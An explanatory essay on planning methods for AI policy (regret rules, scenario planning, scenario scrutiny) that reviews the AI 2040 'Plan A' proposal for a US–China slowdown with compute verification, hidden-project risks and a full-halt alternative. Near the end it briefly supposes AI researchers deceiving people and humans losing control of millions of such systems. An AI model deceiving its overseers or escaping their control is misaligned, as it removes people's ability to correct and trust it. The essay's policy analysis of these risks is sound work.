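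Six parameters were uncertain, but the failures came mainly from three things happening together: rainfall dropped by at least 10 per cent, less of the rain reached the aquifers, and climate change reduced imported water more than expected. The agency then considered checking the gap between supply and demand every five years and acting if it grew too large. That change alone cut the failures to about 30. Adding some early investment in recycling and in storing water for dry years reduced them to 25, and the agency chose that version.

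The plan failed in 60 per cent of the futures tested, but its real chance of failure depends on how likely those futures are. People who disagreed about climate change could still support the revised plan, because they didn't have to agree on a forecast.

In another case, the method exposed a hidden political assumption. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress guaranteed insurers against very large losses from terrorism, and in 2007 it debated whether to renew the guarantee. Two government agencies had concluded that renewal would cost taxpayers money, but they had assumed that a future Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after an attack. RAND varied 17 parameters over thousands of runs and found that renewal saved money under almost any other assumption about compensation. Congress renewed the guarantee. Lempert and colleagues say the analysis contributed significantly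 to the debate, although they were judging their own organisation's work.

A planner can apply the same reasoning by hand to the trial of verification methods described earlier. Suppose the results are useful only if they arrive before AI systems reach a time horizon of 167 hours. The planner doesn't know how fast time horizons double or whether METR's estimate of 27 hours in November 2026 was right. If that estimate was off by a factor of 2.3, the true figure was about 12 or 62 hours. The table shows, for twelve possible futures, how many months systems would take from November 2026 to reach 167 hours.

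| Doubling time | Starting from 12 hours | Starting from 27 hours | Starting from 62 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 11.4 | 7.9 | 4.3 |
| 4.5 months | 17.1 | 11.8 | 6.4 |
| 6 months | 22.8 | 15.8 | 8.6 |
| 7.5 months | 28.5 | 19.7 | 10.7 |

A trial with results in December 2027, 13 months after the estimate, comes too late in seven of the twelve futures. A smaller trial with results in June 2027 comes too late in only two. The larger trial comes too late in every future that starts from 62 hours, even with the slowest doubling, so a better measurement of today's systems would help the funder decide which trial to pay for. The funder could also run the smaller trial first and continue to the larger one if there is time.

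The method works best when analysts have a reliable model of how actions lead to results. Water agencies have good models of rivers and pipes, but nobody has a comparable model of how Congress or the Chinese government would respond to an AI crisis. Running a model many times won't reveal failures it can't represent. Planners can look for some of these failures by writing out in detail how a plan would succeed, an exercise called scenario scrutiny.

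### Regret and expected payoff

Planners who have compared their options across several futures still need a rule for choosing one option. One rule uses regret, the difference between the best payoff available in a given future and the payoff of the chosen action in that future. The planner finds each action's largest regret across all the futures and picks the action with the smallest one. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes how economists have applied this "min-max regret" rule to climate policy.

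Suppose a government has three options. It can build capacity, for example by hiring people who can test AI systems. It can also impose strict limits on AI development early, or it can wait. The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better. The expected payoffs assume a 70 per cent chance of fast progress, 20 per cent of medium and 10 per cent of slow.

| Action | Fast progress | Medium progress | Slow progress | Largest regret | Expected payoff |
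|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build capacity | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5.9 |
| Strict early limits | 10 | 5 | 1 | 7 | 8.1 |
| Wait | 0 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 1.6 |

If progress is fast, the best payoff is 10, so building capacity has a regret of 4 and waiting has a regret of 10. If progress is slow, the best payoff is 8, and strict limits have a regret of 7. Building capacity has the smallest maximum regret, but strict limits have the highest expected payoff.

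The two rules can lead to different choices because only expected payoff uses probabilities. It is the better guide if the planner has good reason to trust them. Min-max regret counts a future with a 1 per cent chance as much as one with a 70 per cent chance, which is reasonable if the planner has no idea which future is coming but otherwise wastes information.

Often the planner doesn't need an exact probability. If the chance of medium progress stays at 20 per cent, strict limits have a higher expected payoff than building capacity whenever the chance of fast progress is above 42.5 per cent. Two officials who put that chance at 50 and 75 per cent can therefore agree on strict limits, while a third who puts it at 30 per cent should prefer building capacity.

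A stranger weakness of min-max regret is that adding an option the rule would never select can change which option it does select. For example, suppose the options also included an emergency halt to all AI development, with payoffs of 14, 0 and −6. Its largest regret is 14, so the rule would not select it. But it raises the best available payoff under fast progress from 10 to 14, which increases the largest regret of building capacity to 8. The rule then selects strict limits, whose largest regret is still 7. Anyone who uses the rule should check whether adding or removing options changes the result.

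A more cautious rule, "max-min", picks the action with the best worst case. Here it also favours building capacity, whose lowest payoff is 5. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* describes this rule as often too conservative, because it depends only on each action's worst case. All these rules assume that someone can put very different results on one scale. People who disagree about how many years of delayed medicines would be worth a lower risk of war will fill in the table differently, and none of these rules can resolve that disagreement.

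Sometimes the best choice is to combine actions. Suppose the government builds capacity now and adopts strict limits if progress turns out to be fast. Acting late might reduce the payoff under fast progress from 10 to 8, giving payoffs of 8, 6 and 5. The largest regret falls to 3 and the expected payoff rises to 7.3. Strict limits from the start have a higher expected payoff only if the chance of fast progress is above about 57 per cent. The combination depends on the government noticing fast progress in time, so planners who use adaptive pathways decide in advance what would make them switch.

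### How timelines and alignment change the strategy

The same comparison works for whole strategies. Most advocacy on transformative AI follows one of three:

- **Cooperative Development:** national and international rules keep trustworthy developers ahead, and their AI systems help defend everyone against dangerous ones.
- **Strategic Advantage:** the United States or a group of allies takes control of AI development and builds a dominant lead, much as in Barnett and Scher's US National Project.
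- **Global Moratorium:** countries slow or stop frontier development above a certain level until they know how to continue safely.

Which action looks best depends heavily on two parameters. The first is how long it will take to build AI that can replace a remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task. The second is the difficulty of alignment, which means ensuring that powerful AI systems pursue the aims people intend.

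| Time left | Easy alignment | Moderately hard alignment | Very hard alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 20 years | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development |
| 5 to 20 years | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development, with stricter oversight | Global Moratorium |
| Less than 5 years | Strategic Advantage | Strategic Advantage or Global Moratorium | Global Moratorium |

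With plenty of time, regulators can learn as they go and researchers can work on alignment, so the least drastic strategy is enough. Short timelines give countries more reason to race and less chance to negotiate. If alignment is easy, a dominant and well-intentioned developer could then protect others from misuse. If alignment is very hard, it doesn't matter who wins the race, because nobody could control the result. With only about three years left, a moratorium may be preferable even if alignment is easy, since governments would have too little time to prepare for misuse and conflict.

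The entries are judgements that assume all three strategies are feasible and the planner has no other reason to prefer one. In practice, a moratorium is probably the hardest to achieve. Someone who expects Strategic Advantage to cause a war should rate that strategy lower throughout.

AI Futures Project's forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 would put the world in the bottom row. For a planner who accepts that forecast, the choice of strategy depends mainly on how hard alignment is, so refining the forecast by a few months helps little. Research that measures this difficulty would therefore be useful whichever strategy turns out to be right.

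The strategies also differ in how easily governments can abandon them. A government that starts with Cooperative Development can later tighten the rules into a moratorium or take over the companies. One that starts with Strategic Advantage will have made its rivals less willing to cooperate. Ending a moratorium is risky because AI could advance very suddenly if chips kept improving in the meantime. A planner who is unsure about alignment thus has some reason to start with Cooperative Development, so long as there is still time to change course.

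### Preparing too early or too late

Many people argue that governments should plan for fast progress because preparing too little would be worse than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues compare the two mistakes. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards, and governments may respond with chaotic regulation. If governments prepare and it arrives in 2050 instead, they will have spent money early on specialists and on ways to test and monitor AI, all of which are useful anyway.

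The case against preparing starts with the damage that some preparations do. Premature or badly designed regulation can favour large companies over start-ups, discourage open models and hold back AI tools for defence. These harms are easy to overlook because they are spread out and delayed, and nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. The argument for preparing also has no natural limit, since one can defend any safety measure by pointing to a possible catastrophe.

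A rough calculation shows where each side is right. Suppose a disaster would cost a trillion dollars, the chance of fast progress is 30 per cent, and a measure reduces the chance of the disaster by one percentage point if progress is fast. The measure is then worth about 3 billion dollars, which easily justifies a testing centre that costs 100 million but not a rule that costs the economy 20 billion. The argument from unequal costs compares the cost of the disaster with the cost of preparing, but leaves out how much preparing would reduce the risk. If the disaster is human extinction, the estimated loss can be so large that almost any measure passes this test. Planners should then apply the same reasoning to the measure itself, because a rule that concentrates AI in a few hands also carries a small risk of a permanent catastrophe.

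Sarma and colleagues recommend starting with actions that are valuable however fast AI progresses, such as building technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, and forums for international coordination. In their view, the case for aggressive near-term safety requirements depends on fast progress, and the case for a wait-and-see approach to jobs depends on slow progress. A government that waits for job losses before raising unemployment benefits still needs to prepare early, because passing the laws and building the administrative systems takes years.

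This advice is sound but limited, because it postpones the hardest choice. Testing AI systems doesn't make them safe unless someone can act on the results, and imposing strict limits in response would be a contingent action. Sarma and colleagues come closer to taking a side on security, where they want governments to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. They also concede that many of their recommended preparations would not be ready in time if the most aggressive forecasts are right. Planners who take those forecasts seriously therefore need robust actions that can also be carried out quickly.

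### Does scenario planning improve decisions?

The best-known evidence for scenario planning is success stories. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* describes a credit union whose only corporate sponsor was the energy company Enron. Its managers had considered scenarios in which they couldn't rely on Enron for growth and had reduced their dependence, so it survived when Enron collapsed in 2001. But the article also calls evidence of the method's effect on executives' judgement "almost nonexistent" and says the few experiments have conflicting results.

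Reviews of the research reach similar conclusions. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* covered 52 studies and found a shortage of research on whether scenarios influence policy. *Scenario Planning as organizational intervention*, a 2017 review, found too few large empirical studies to combine their results statistically.

Some of the best evidence comes from three field experiments that Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues report in *Effect of scenario planning on field experts' judgment of long-range investment decisions*. Experts came to favour an investment more if it proved useful in a scenario they had worked with, and less if it did not, but using several scenarios made them neither more nor less confident overall. The experiments show that scenarios can change people's judgements, but not that the new judgements are better. Whoever chooses the scenarios therefore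 has a lot of influence. For example, European officials who work only with futures in which open models cause serious harm will probably become keener on restricting them.

Organisations may also ignore the results. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 24 large Australian companies that reported on climate scenarios. Many treated the exercise as a formality. Most gave little detail about how they had built or used the scenarios, and only some could point to concrete changes in investment, business models or risk management.

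In 2005, the director of NASA's Johnson Space Center asked for a twenty-year strategy, and a team developed three scenarios that took account of the growth of private and foreign space programmes. Many of the centre's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic, and in 2006 they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own. Chermack and colleagues, who favour scenario planning, report that the rejected ideas later contributed to partnerships with industry and a new post of chief technologist. However, a NASA insider led the research behind this account, and the centre might have made these changes anyway once private companies began flying to space.

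A foundation or ministry could collect better evidence at little cost. Before a scenario exercise, each staff member could rank the actions under consideration and write down their reasons. Half the staff could then work through the scenarios while the other half spent the same time discussing the actions as usual, and everyone could rank the actions again. If the scenarios changed no more rankings than the usual discussion did, the organisation would have little reason to pay for another scenario exercise.

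## Testing a plan by writing it out as a scenario

Scenario scrutiny means testing a proposal by writing a detailed, plausible story in which it succeeds. The method comes from AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (October 2025). Working out month by month how a plan would unfold can reveal problems that a comparison of futures does not. Scenario planners mostly use stories to explore what might happen, but here they use one to find the weak points of a single proposal.

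The writer keeps asking what happens next and whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor is already doing what best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. Suppose the United States and China sign an agreement to limit AI training. The writer must then work out what a Chinese general, an American chief executive and a chip smuggler would each do the following month. Actors can behave foolishly if the writer gives a reason. One reader objected that the method fails with leaders like Trump, whose policy might shift more after a public insult from Xi Jinping than after any change in incentives. The writer can include such an insult in the scenario and check whether the plan still works.

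Even a one-page story is better than none, but a good story doesn't prove that a plan is good. AI Futures Project compares the story to the blueprint and cost estimates that a builder submits with a bid. These aren't enough to win the contract, but they let the client reject unrealistic bids early.

### What the exercise exposes

Writing out a scenario shows that some appealing proposals have no content. Someone who calls for "democratic, multinational development" of human-level AI doesn't have a proposal yet if they can't write a scene that specifies who votes, on what, and what happens when the United States loses the vote.

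Other proposals rely on a bad analogy. The case for retraining workers displaced by AI is that workers displaced by earlier machines eventually found new kinds of jobs. But in a scenario where AI can do all office work, the office workers move into manual jobs, which also disappear once automated researchers solve robotics.

Writing a story also makes people think past the point where they usually stop. Many strategists want the United States to beat China to human-level AI. The essayist Gwern asks what the country would do next if it had, say, a year before China caught up. It could sabotage Chinese projects, sell China the technology or simply enjoy the economic growth, and strategists need to choose between these to know what winning the race is for.

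The hidden optimism in a plan is often an assumption that some actor will ignore its own interests. Someone drafting a treaty, for example, may forget that countries that were racing the day before will look for ways to cheat. Readers can test for hidden optimism by asking what happens if alignment is much harder than expected, if a chief executive secretly wants to be a dictator, or if China has time to build its own supply of advanced chips.

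A proposal can also be sensible but miss the main danger. Legal liability, for example, would make AI companies pay for harm they cause. AI Futures Project tests it in the world of *AI 2027*, where a fictional American company speeds up its research fiftyfold with an AI system that may not be aligned, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. The company risks losing control of the AI if it continues and losing the race if it stops, and the threat of a lawsuit resolves neither problem. Supporters can reply that liability is meant for misuse, or that it is only one part of a package. AI Futures Project accepts both replies, but wants supporters to write a scenario in which liability does matter and then estimate how likely it is.

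### The verification crash programme

Scenario scrutiny changed the priorities of AI Futures Project, which invented the method. The group wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had a "superhuman coder". While writing the story, the group realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without ways to verify compliance, and that much of the technology for this did not exist. It therefore added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" earlier in the story, named after the American crash programme for COVID-19 vaccines.

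A planner working backwards from a pause would also find that it needs verification, but the scenario added dates, which showed how early the work has to start. If monitoring equipment takes two years to develop and the next president wants an agreement in effect on taking office in January 2029, engineers have to start in January 2027, under a president who rejects a slowdown. This is only one case, reported by the people who devised the method, but it did change what they wanted someone to do now.

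### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026 six authors, including Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, published the AI Futures Project's full scenario, *AI 2040*, usually known as Plan A. It is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040; without the delay, it would have arrived in 2030. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, report that the authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 per cent.

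The story depends on several starting assumptions:

- AI keeps advancing about as fast as in *AI 2027* and dominates the 2028 presidential election.
- The new president acts in 2029, about a year before the Automated Coder arrives.
- The American government makes good decisions throughout, while everyone else follows their own incentives, which for China includes cheating where it can.
- China accepts a deal because it also fears losing control of AI, and because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie.

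Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the project, describes the agreement. It would work as follows:

1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. Only a few companies design these chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors can check that they go to licensed customers.
2. Each government establishes where the other's existing chips are. Most are in data centres that are too large to hide, and sales records help to trace the rest. The authors estimate that this would find 98.5 per cent of them.
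3. The owners move their chips to licensed data centres, where the other country's inspectors make sure that monitoring equipment is in place and working.
4. The two countries set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they stop at the level of the best human experts.
5. AI systems at that level work on alignment inside heavily guarded data centres. Once people are very confident that the systems are aligned, perhaps around 2040, governments give them the final say over the most dangerous decisions, such as launching nuclear weapons.

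The equipment in the third step would take one to two years to develop. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes one possible design. Taps copy the data that flow through a data centre's network, and a small, simple device turns the copies into digital fingerprints. The fingerprints commit the operator to a record before anyone knows which parts the inspectors will check. The inspectors choose a random sample, and separate hardware with no outside connection can repeat the computations and compare the results. Sampling keeps the cost down. If a forbidden training run accounts for 1 per cent of the records, a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including part of it, however large the data centre is.

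Rodriguez and Cox put the cost of the initial hardware at several billion dollars, with perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent added to the price of each new data centre. Time may be a tighter constraint than money. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that, by the project's own assessment, engineers have not started core parts of the work or are behind schedule on them. Yet in the story, the two countries go from early prototypes to accounting for nearly all the world's AI compute in about three years.

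The scenario also includes a plan for the deal's collapse. Compute keeps growing during the slowdown, so a race that restarted later could have ten or a hundred times as much compute and go even faster. Under the plan, called "mutually assured compute destruction", each country puts new data centres where the other could destroy them, with Chinese ones in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. If the deal fails, both countries lose the data centres they have built since it began.

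### Why the slowdown has a time limit

The plan is meant to finish within a decade or so because the agreement isn't expected to last. Astral Codex Ten cites the START treaties on nuclear weapons, which held for a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. A hidden project could also use the 1.5 per cent of chips that inspectors miss to build a dangerous system in somewhat more than a decade. As chips and algorithms improve, a university's computers might eventually be enough. A long delay also leaves people exposed for longer to other dangers that advanced AI could help prevent, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

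According to Friedman, the authors estimate a 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were constant, that would be about 6 per cent a year.

| Years of cooperation needed | Chance that the agreement fails first |
|---|---|
| 5 | 28% |
| 10 | 48% |
| 20 | 73% |
| 50 | 96% |

A plan that needs fifty years of cooperation would almost certainly fail, and Plan A itself has only about an even chance of lasting long enough. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that even if the deal goes ahead, there would be roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe.

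### What follows for the next year

Some of the actions Plan A requires must begin well before 2029. The table lists the main ones from Kokotajlo's interview, each with an assumption it depends on.

| Action | Assumption | Use without a US–China deal |
|---|---|---|
| Develop monitoring equipment and let hostile testers attack it | Nearly all AI compute stays in large data centres | Checking compliance with domestic rules |
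| Track chips | Chips are hard to find once they have changed hands without a record | Enforcing export controls |
| Make companies use 80% of their compute for customers and only 20% for research | Inspectors can tell the two uses apart | Slowing domestic AI research |
| Protect whistleblowers | Employees will notice breaches that instruments miss | Enforcing any AI law |
| Hire AI specialists into government | Officials will have to judge companies' safety claims | Useful in almost any future |

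The limit on research compute would cause a shorter delay than it might seem. A company that now used half its compute for research would have to cut that amount by 60 per cent. But if its total compute grew 2.6-fold a year, METR's starting value for compute growth, its research compute would return to its old level within a year. A longer delay would require limiting total compute as well.

For the monitoring equipment, the American think tank IFP recommends that CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, lead a consortium with industry to prototype and deploy verification technology. The United States could do this without China's agreement. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. In Kokotajlo's view, slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because Chinese progress relies heavily on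 American progress.

Forecasts have moved since July, and Lifland and colleagues now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Plan A's starting point, a year before the Automated Coder, may therefore have arrived already. In a comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, one of the authors wrote that hidden projects would be much more worrying if the deal began after that milestone. Even if engineers started on the monitoring equipment today, it would not be ready until sometime between December 2027 and December 2028.

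Governments that wanted a deal before then could begin with cruder checks. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement points out that Plan A starts with a temporary full shutdown. Inspectors can tell that a large data centre is idle by how little electricity it uses, without knowing anything about its software. Inspectors would need the advanced equipment only when the two countries wanted to switch the data centres back on.

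### Bargaining over relative power

Friedman argues that a shared danger isn't enough for a deal, because the United States and China disagree about which of them should lead in AI. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to American algorithms and time to catch up, and Washington is likely to reject a deal for those reasons. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

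A calculation shows when this objection holds. Suppose winning the race is worth 100 points to either country, losing is worth nothing, and a deal can divide the 100 points between them. American leaders think they have an 80 per cent chance of winning, so they want at least 80 points. If Chinese leaders agree that their chance is 20 per cent, an 80–20 split leaves neither side worse off. But if Chinese leaders put their chance at 50 per cent, the two sides want 130 points between them, and no split will satisfy both. Fear of catastrophe reduces what each side demands. If both think that racing has a 25 per cent chance of ending in a disaster that leaves both with nothing, their demands fall to 60 and 37.5 points. These total less than 100, so a deal is possible.

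The prospects for a deal depend on how much leaders fear a catastrophe and whether they agree about who is winning. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review, casts doubt on whether they would agree. The United States leads in AI models by perhaps eight months, but China leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity generation and much else, so it may not believe that it is about to lose. Kokotajlo replied that if China catches up, it will have less reason to want a deal and the United States will have more.

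The same review criticises Plan A for including no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode, a Chinese company discovers how to make AI systems learn on the job. American regulators want to ban the technique and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents shout and threaten until they agree. In such a dispute, each country threatens to destroy the other's data centres. Radar can detect a nuclear launch, but only a panel of experts, who would often disagree, could judge that an AI project had become too dangerous. Friedman adds that because the data centres are vulnerable to attack, one side might be tempted to strike first during a false alarm.

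Kokotajlo replied that the authors had debated how much structure to add, would welcome a better one, and thought even this loose arrangement was significantly better than the status quo. It may be better, but that doesn't explain why a government would sign. A funder who wants to make Plan A more plausible could therefore pay lawyers and former diplomats to draft a dispute procedure, which would cost far less than the monitoring hardware.

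### Domestic politics

In Plan A, an alarmed president quickly gets the AI companies to comply and commits the country to a decade-long regime. Friedman points out that private companies own the data centres, Congress controls spending, courts can block orders, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. China is good at directing industry but poorly suited to independent audits and honest disclosure of military work. In Friedman's view, Plan A gives each country the other's strengths as well as its own.

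*Plan A* partly answers this by arguing that political will should grow as AI's effects become larger. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, supports this with the example of COVID-19, when governments ordered lockdowns and handed out trillions of dollars, measures that had seemed impossible weeks before. This shows that governments can act fast in an emergency. It is weaker evidence that they can persist, because most of those measures ended within a few years, and a deal that began in 2029 would have to survive the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036.

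A reader of AI Futures Project's blog raised another possibility, that a government which took superintelligence seriously would nationalise the AI companies. Voters already distrust these companies, and candidates competing to sound bold might well promise to take them over. Plan A relies on many companies in several countries reaching the frontier to prevent anyone from gaining too much power, so nationalisation would remove one of its main safeguards.

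Friedman would start with smaller steps, such as crisis hotlines, shared tests for specific dangerous capabilities and limited inspections of civilian data centres. The new US–China channel for AI incidents is one such step. Planners can support it whether or not they believe in Plan A.

Friedman also objects that a story meant to test a policy cannot assume the political change on which the policy depends. This is right, but it rules out only part of the test. Because the scenario assumes a wise American government, it cannot show whether the actual government would adopt Plan A. It can still be used to examine whether China would cheat and whether inspectors would notice.

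### Monitoring and privacy

Many critics think Plan A would create a surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that its chip rules resemble those on many ordinary products. Factories, buyers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell chips.

This is a reasonable answer about chips, but *Is it Actually a Deal?* focuses more on what people type. The monitoring would give governments physical access to the readable text of almost everything that passes through AI systems, in a world where people use AI to run businesses and election campaigns. Plan A reserves some computing for private use with no stored records, but the guaranteed amount is equivalent to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The least private category is equivalent to up to 100 billion, a million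 times as many.

Kokotajlo answered that surveillance would be even worse under most alternatives, because fewer companies would control the best systems and the public would know less about them. He added that Plan A would still work with a much larger private share. If so, changing that part would do the plan little harm. But a government could still drop the privacy rules once the taps were in place, which is a reason to develop equipment that can check a computation without revealing its contents.

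### Hidden projects

Under *Additional research for Plan A*, a reader quotes the authors' estimate that a competent Chinese effort could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States clear evidence. One of the authors, commenting on Mowshowitz's post, wrote that a hidden project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal. The author gave it around a 10 per cent chance of reaching the level of top human experts undetected before 2040.

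That estimate depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. If software efficiency kept growing fivefold a year, a hidden project would make up a thirtyfold shortage of compute in about two years. To make the shortage last a decade, the two governments would also have to slow research on algorithms enough to keep efficiency growth to no more than about 40 per cent a year.

Plan A would slow algorithmic progress partly through "total research transparency", which requires companies to publish how they train their models. Companies would then have less reason to invest in algorithms that their rivals could copy. But hidden projects could also copy the published algorithms. According to a reader of AI Futures Project's announcement, co-author Romeo Dean has accepted that most of the slowdown in algorithms would have to come from regulation. *Total research transparency would be nice*, by a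 member of METR's staff, calls full transparency "a very tall order", since companies would have to give up very valuable secrets and the United States much of its lead. The METR employee expects a more limited system in which outside auditors see what the public cannot.

### The case for a full halt

Some critics think Plan A allows too much. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, also led by the United States and China, that would cap the size of training runs and restrict dangerous research while leaving today's AI applications available. The cap would stay in place until development could continue without the risk of catastrophe, whereas Plan A's would rise on a schedule.

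A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement used scenario scrutiny to argue for an even stronger version. In the reader's story, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new set of training data that makes its model slightly smarter. The American regulator has only 200 staff, who are also dealing with complaints about biased models and an ocean data centre that harms fish. By the time they raise the matter with India, several other companies have copied the technique, and no president wants a diplomatic crisis over such a small improvement. The reader concludes that this kind of regulation could slow algorithmic progress by a factor of two at most.

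The reader would instead destroy a large share of existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines inside. Governments are better at controlling physical objects than ideas. If the agreement later failed, rebuilding the industry and training advanced AI again would take 10 to 20 years, enough time to negotiate another agreement.

One author answered that this was plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but was mainly worried about a hidden project with 100,000 chips. Such a project would hardly matter in Plan A, but it could give its owner a large advantage if everyone else had given up advanced computing. The reader replied that chips wear out in about five years and that spies would probably find the project.

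The choice between Plan A and a full halt depends mainly on whether people can safely use expert-level AI systems for alignment research. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in a decade, but thinks it plausible that a vast number of fast AI researchers could do so within a few years, if the AIs aren't deceiving anyone. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post thinks people would lose control of millions of such systems whatever the rules. Anyone who agrees with the commenter should prefer the halt, even though it would need to last much longer. Neither plan makes sense for people who don't expect superintelligence for decades, and Mowshowitz accepts that they should reject Plan A.

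### Tabletop exercises

A single writer who invents every actor's moves can easily make the opponents too cooperative. In a tabletop exercise, different people play the actors. AI Futures Project runs one and finds it useful because each player pursues the goals of an assigned role, which keeps the resulting stories roughly in equilibrium. Someone playing China, for example, has a strong incentive to check whether the agreement's drafter overlooked a way to hide chips.

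Intelligence Rising, another game about the development of advanced AI, works similarly. Teams play governments and AI companies. Over several turns, they decide what to research and which policies to adopt, and facilitators tell them the consequences.

The evidence that such games change plans is mostly anecdotal. AI Futures Project gives a good reason to expect useful stories from its exercise, but doesn't compare the players' plans before and afterwards. Games are also a poor way to estimate probabilities. If an agreement collapses in three games out of ten, the true rate for similar players could be between about 7 and 65 per cent. Chinese leaders may also behave quite differently from the people who play them. The results also depend on the facilitators' beliefs, because the facilitators decide whether a secret project succeeds.

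Games are better at finding specific failures, and one game can be enough to do so. A team could write down its plan for the next year before playing, then afterwards record each change to the plan and the move that prompted it. For example, if players hid chips by declaring them broken, the team could add a rule that inspectors must see every discarded chip. If the team changes nothing after several games, either its plan is very good or its opponents didn't try hard enough to defeat it.

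### What the method costs

A story has to follow one path, so its writer can't show which events are likely and which are guesses. Readers may then argue about details that don't affect the argument. Richard Ngo, who helped critique Plan A while it was being written, suggested removing the dates because people would fixate on 2040. Mowshowitz disagreed, arguing that critics would have mocked a plan without dates. The dates are worth including for planning, because setting them showed that work on verification had to start early. Marking which details matter to the argument can reduce the confusion. Ngo also found it hard to tell which parts of Plan A were goals and which were there for realism. A supplement addresses this problem, but most readers won't see it.

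Length is also a drawback. A busy official can read a list of principles in a minute, but not a story that runs to 2040 and has more than a dozen supplements. A reader in *AI 2040 Plan A thread* doubted that policymakers would find such a strange document persuasive. AI Futures Project recommends giving officials a short list of the main ideas alongside the story.

A more serious problem is that writers can come to believe their own stories. People tend to rate an event as more likely when they can easily imagine it, as writers can after months of work on a scenario. They may also feel that they understand a step they have only described. For example, a scenario may just say "China agrees" when reaching that agreement could take years of negotiation. Outside reviewers, especially those who dislike the plan, can catch some of these gaps.

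AI Futures Project says the biggest risk may be anchoring on a single scenario, since even a writer's best guess about the future may be unlikely. The remedy is to write more scenarios. *Additional research for Plan A* calls for competing ones, including some for plans that are less desirable but easier to carry out, because nobody has publicly worked out the alternatives in nearly as much depth as Plan A. Until someone does, Plan A will look more complete than its rivals partly because more people have worked on it. A funder choosing between Plan A and a full halt could pay supporters of the halt to write a scenario for it in the same detail, including the year in which a government first tries to cheat.

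## Deciding what to do first

When AI Futures Project wrote out its scenario, it found that engineers have to begin work on verification years before anyone signs an agreement. Most plans contain many such early steps. The off switch in the earlier example had five preconditions with three routes to each, which makes fifteen possible projects. Few foundations or ministries could start them all at once.

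A theory of change often doesn't help people decide what to do first. One forum reader, commenting on an AI safety group's theory, complained that people neglect such documents after writing them because they show a route to the goal but not who does what by when. The reader recommended a critical path plan, of the kind NASA used for Apollo.

### Five questions about each task

A planner can ask the same questions about every task on the list:

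1. **When is the latest that it can start?** A task that has to start next month comes before one that can wait until 2028, even if the later one matters more.
2. **How many later steps depend on it?** Until someone defines which chips count as advanced, nobody can write a chip registry, a resale rule or an inspector's checklist.
3. **Is it a robust action?**
4. **Could people do it better later,** with more money, more staff or better AI tools?
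5. **Is there someone who can do it?**

Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends that AI companies publish information about how far they have automated their own research. This action does well on the second and third questions. Outside experts could use the information to model the trend, and officials could use it to respond, whether progress is fast or slow.

Planners tend to forget the last question, whether anyone suitable is free to do the work. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, an appeal for recruits to work on verification, describes a young field short of talent, funding and people to coordinate it. The field needs cryptographers, data-centre network engineers and hardware specialists from high-frequency trading, as well as salespeople and founders who can get suppliers ready. If nobody suitable is free, the first task is to recruit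 or train someone, and the time this takes counts towards the total time needed.

The first step is to deal with tasks that nobody can do. Adding up scores on the five questions would be a mistake, because these tasks will not happen however well they score on the other four. The next step is to set aside tasks that people could do better later, and then sort the rest by the latest date they can start. Robustness and the number of dependent steps can settle close calls. The difficult cases are tasks that people could do better later but that also take a long time.

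### Counting back from a deadline

Critical path planning, which engineers have used on large projects since the 1950s, gives the latest start by subtraction:

latest start = deadline − lead time of the step − lead times of everything that must come after it

If several chains of work follow a step, the planner subtracts the longest one.

If an agreement is to begin in January 2029 and testers need six months to try out the monitoring equipment, engineers have to finish the equipment by July 2028.

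| Equipment | Time to develop | Time for trials | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elaborate | 24 months | 6 months | July 2026 |
| Simpler | 12 months | 6 months | July 2027 |

Engineers who start on the elaborate equipment in January 2027 are six months late. They could delay the agreement to July 2029, use the simpler equipment first, or run the trials during the last six months of development. The third option moves the latest start to January 2027, but the testers might find a flaw after the design is nearly finished.

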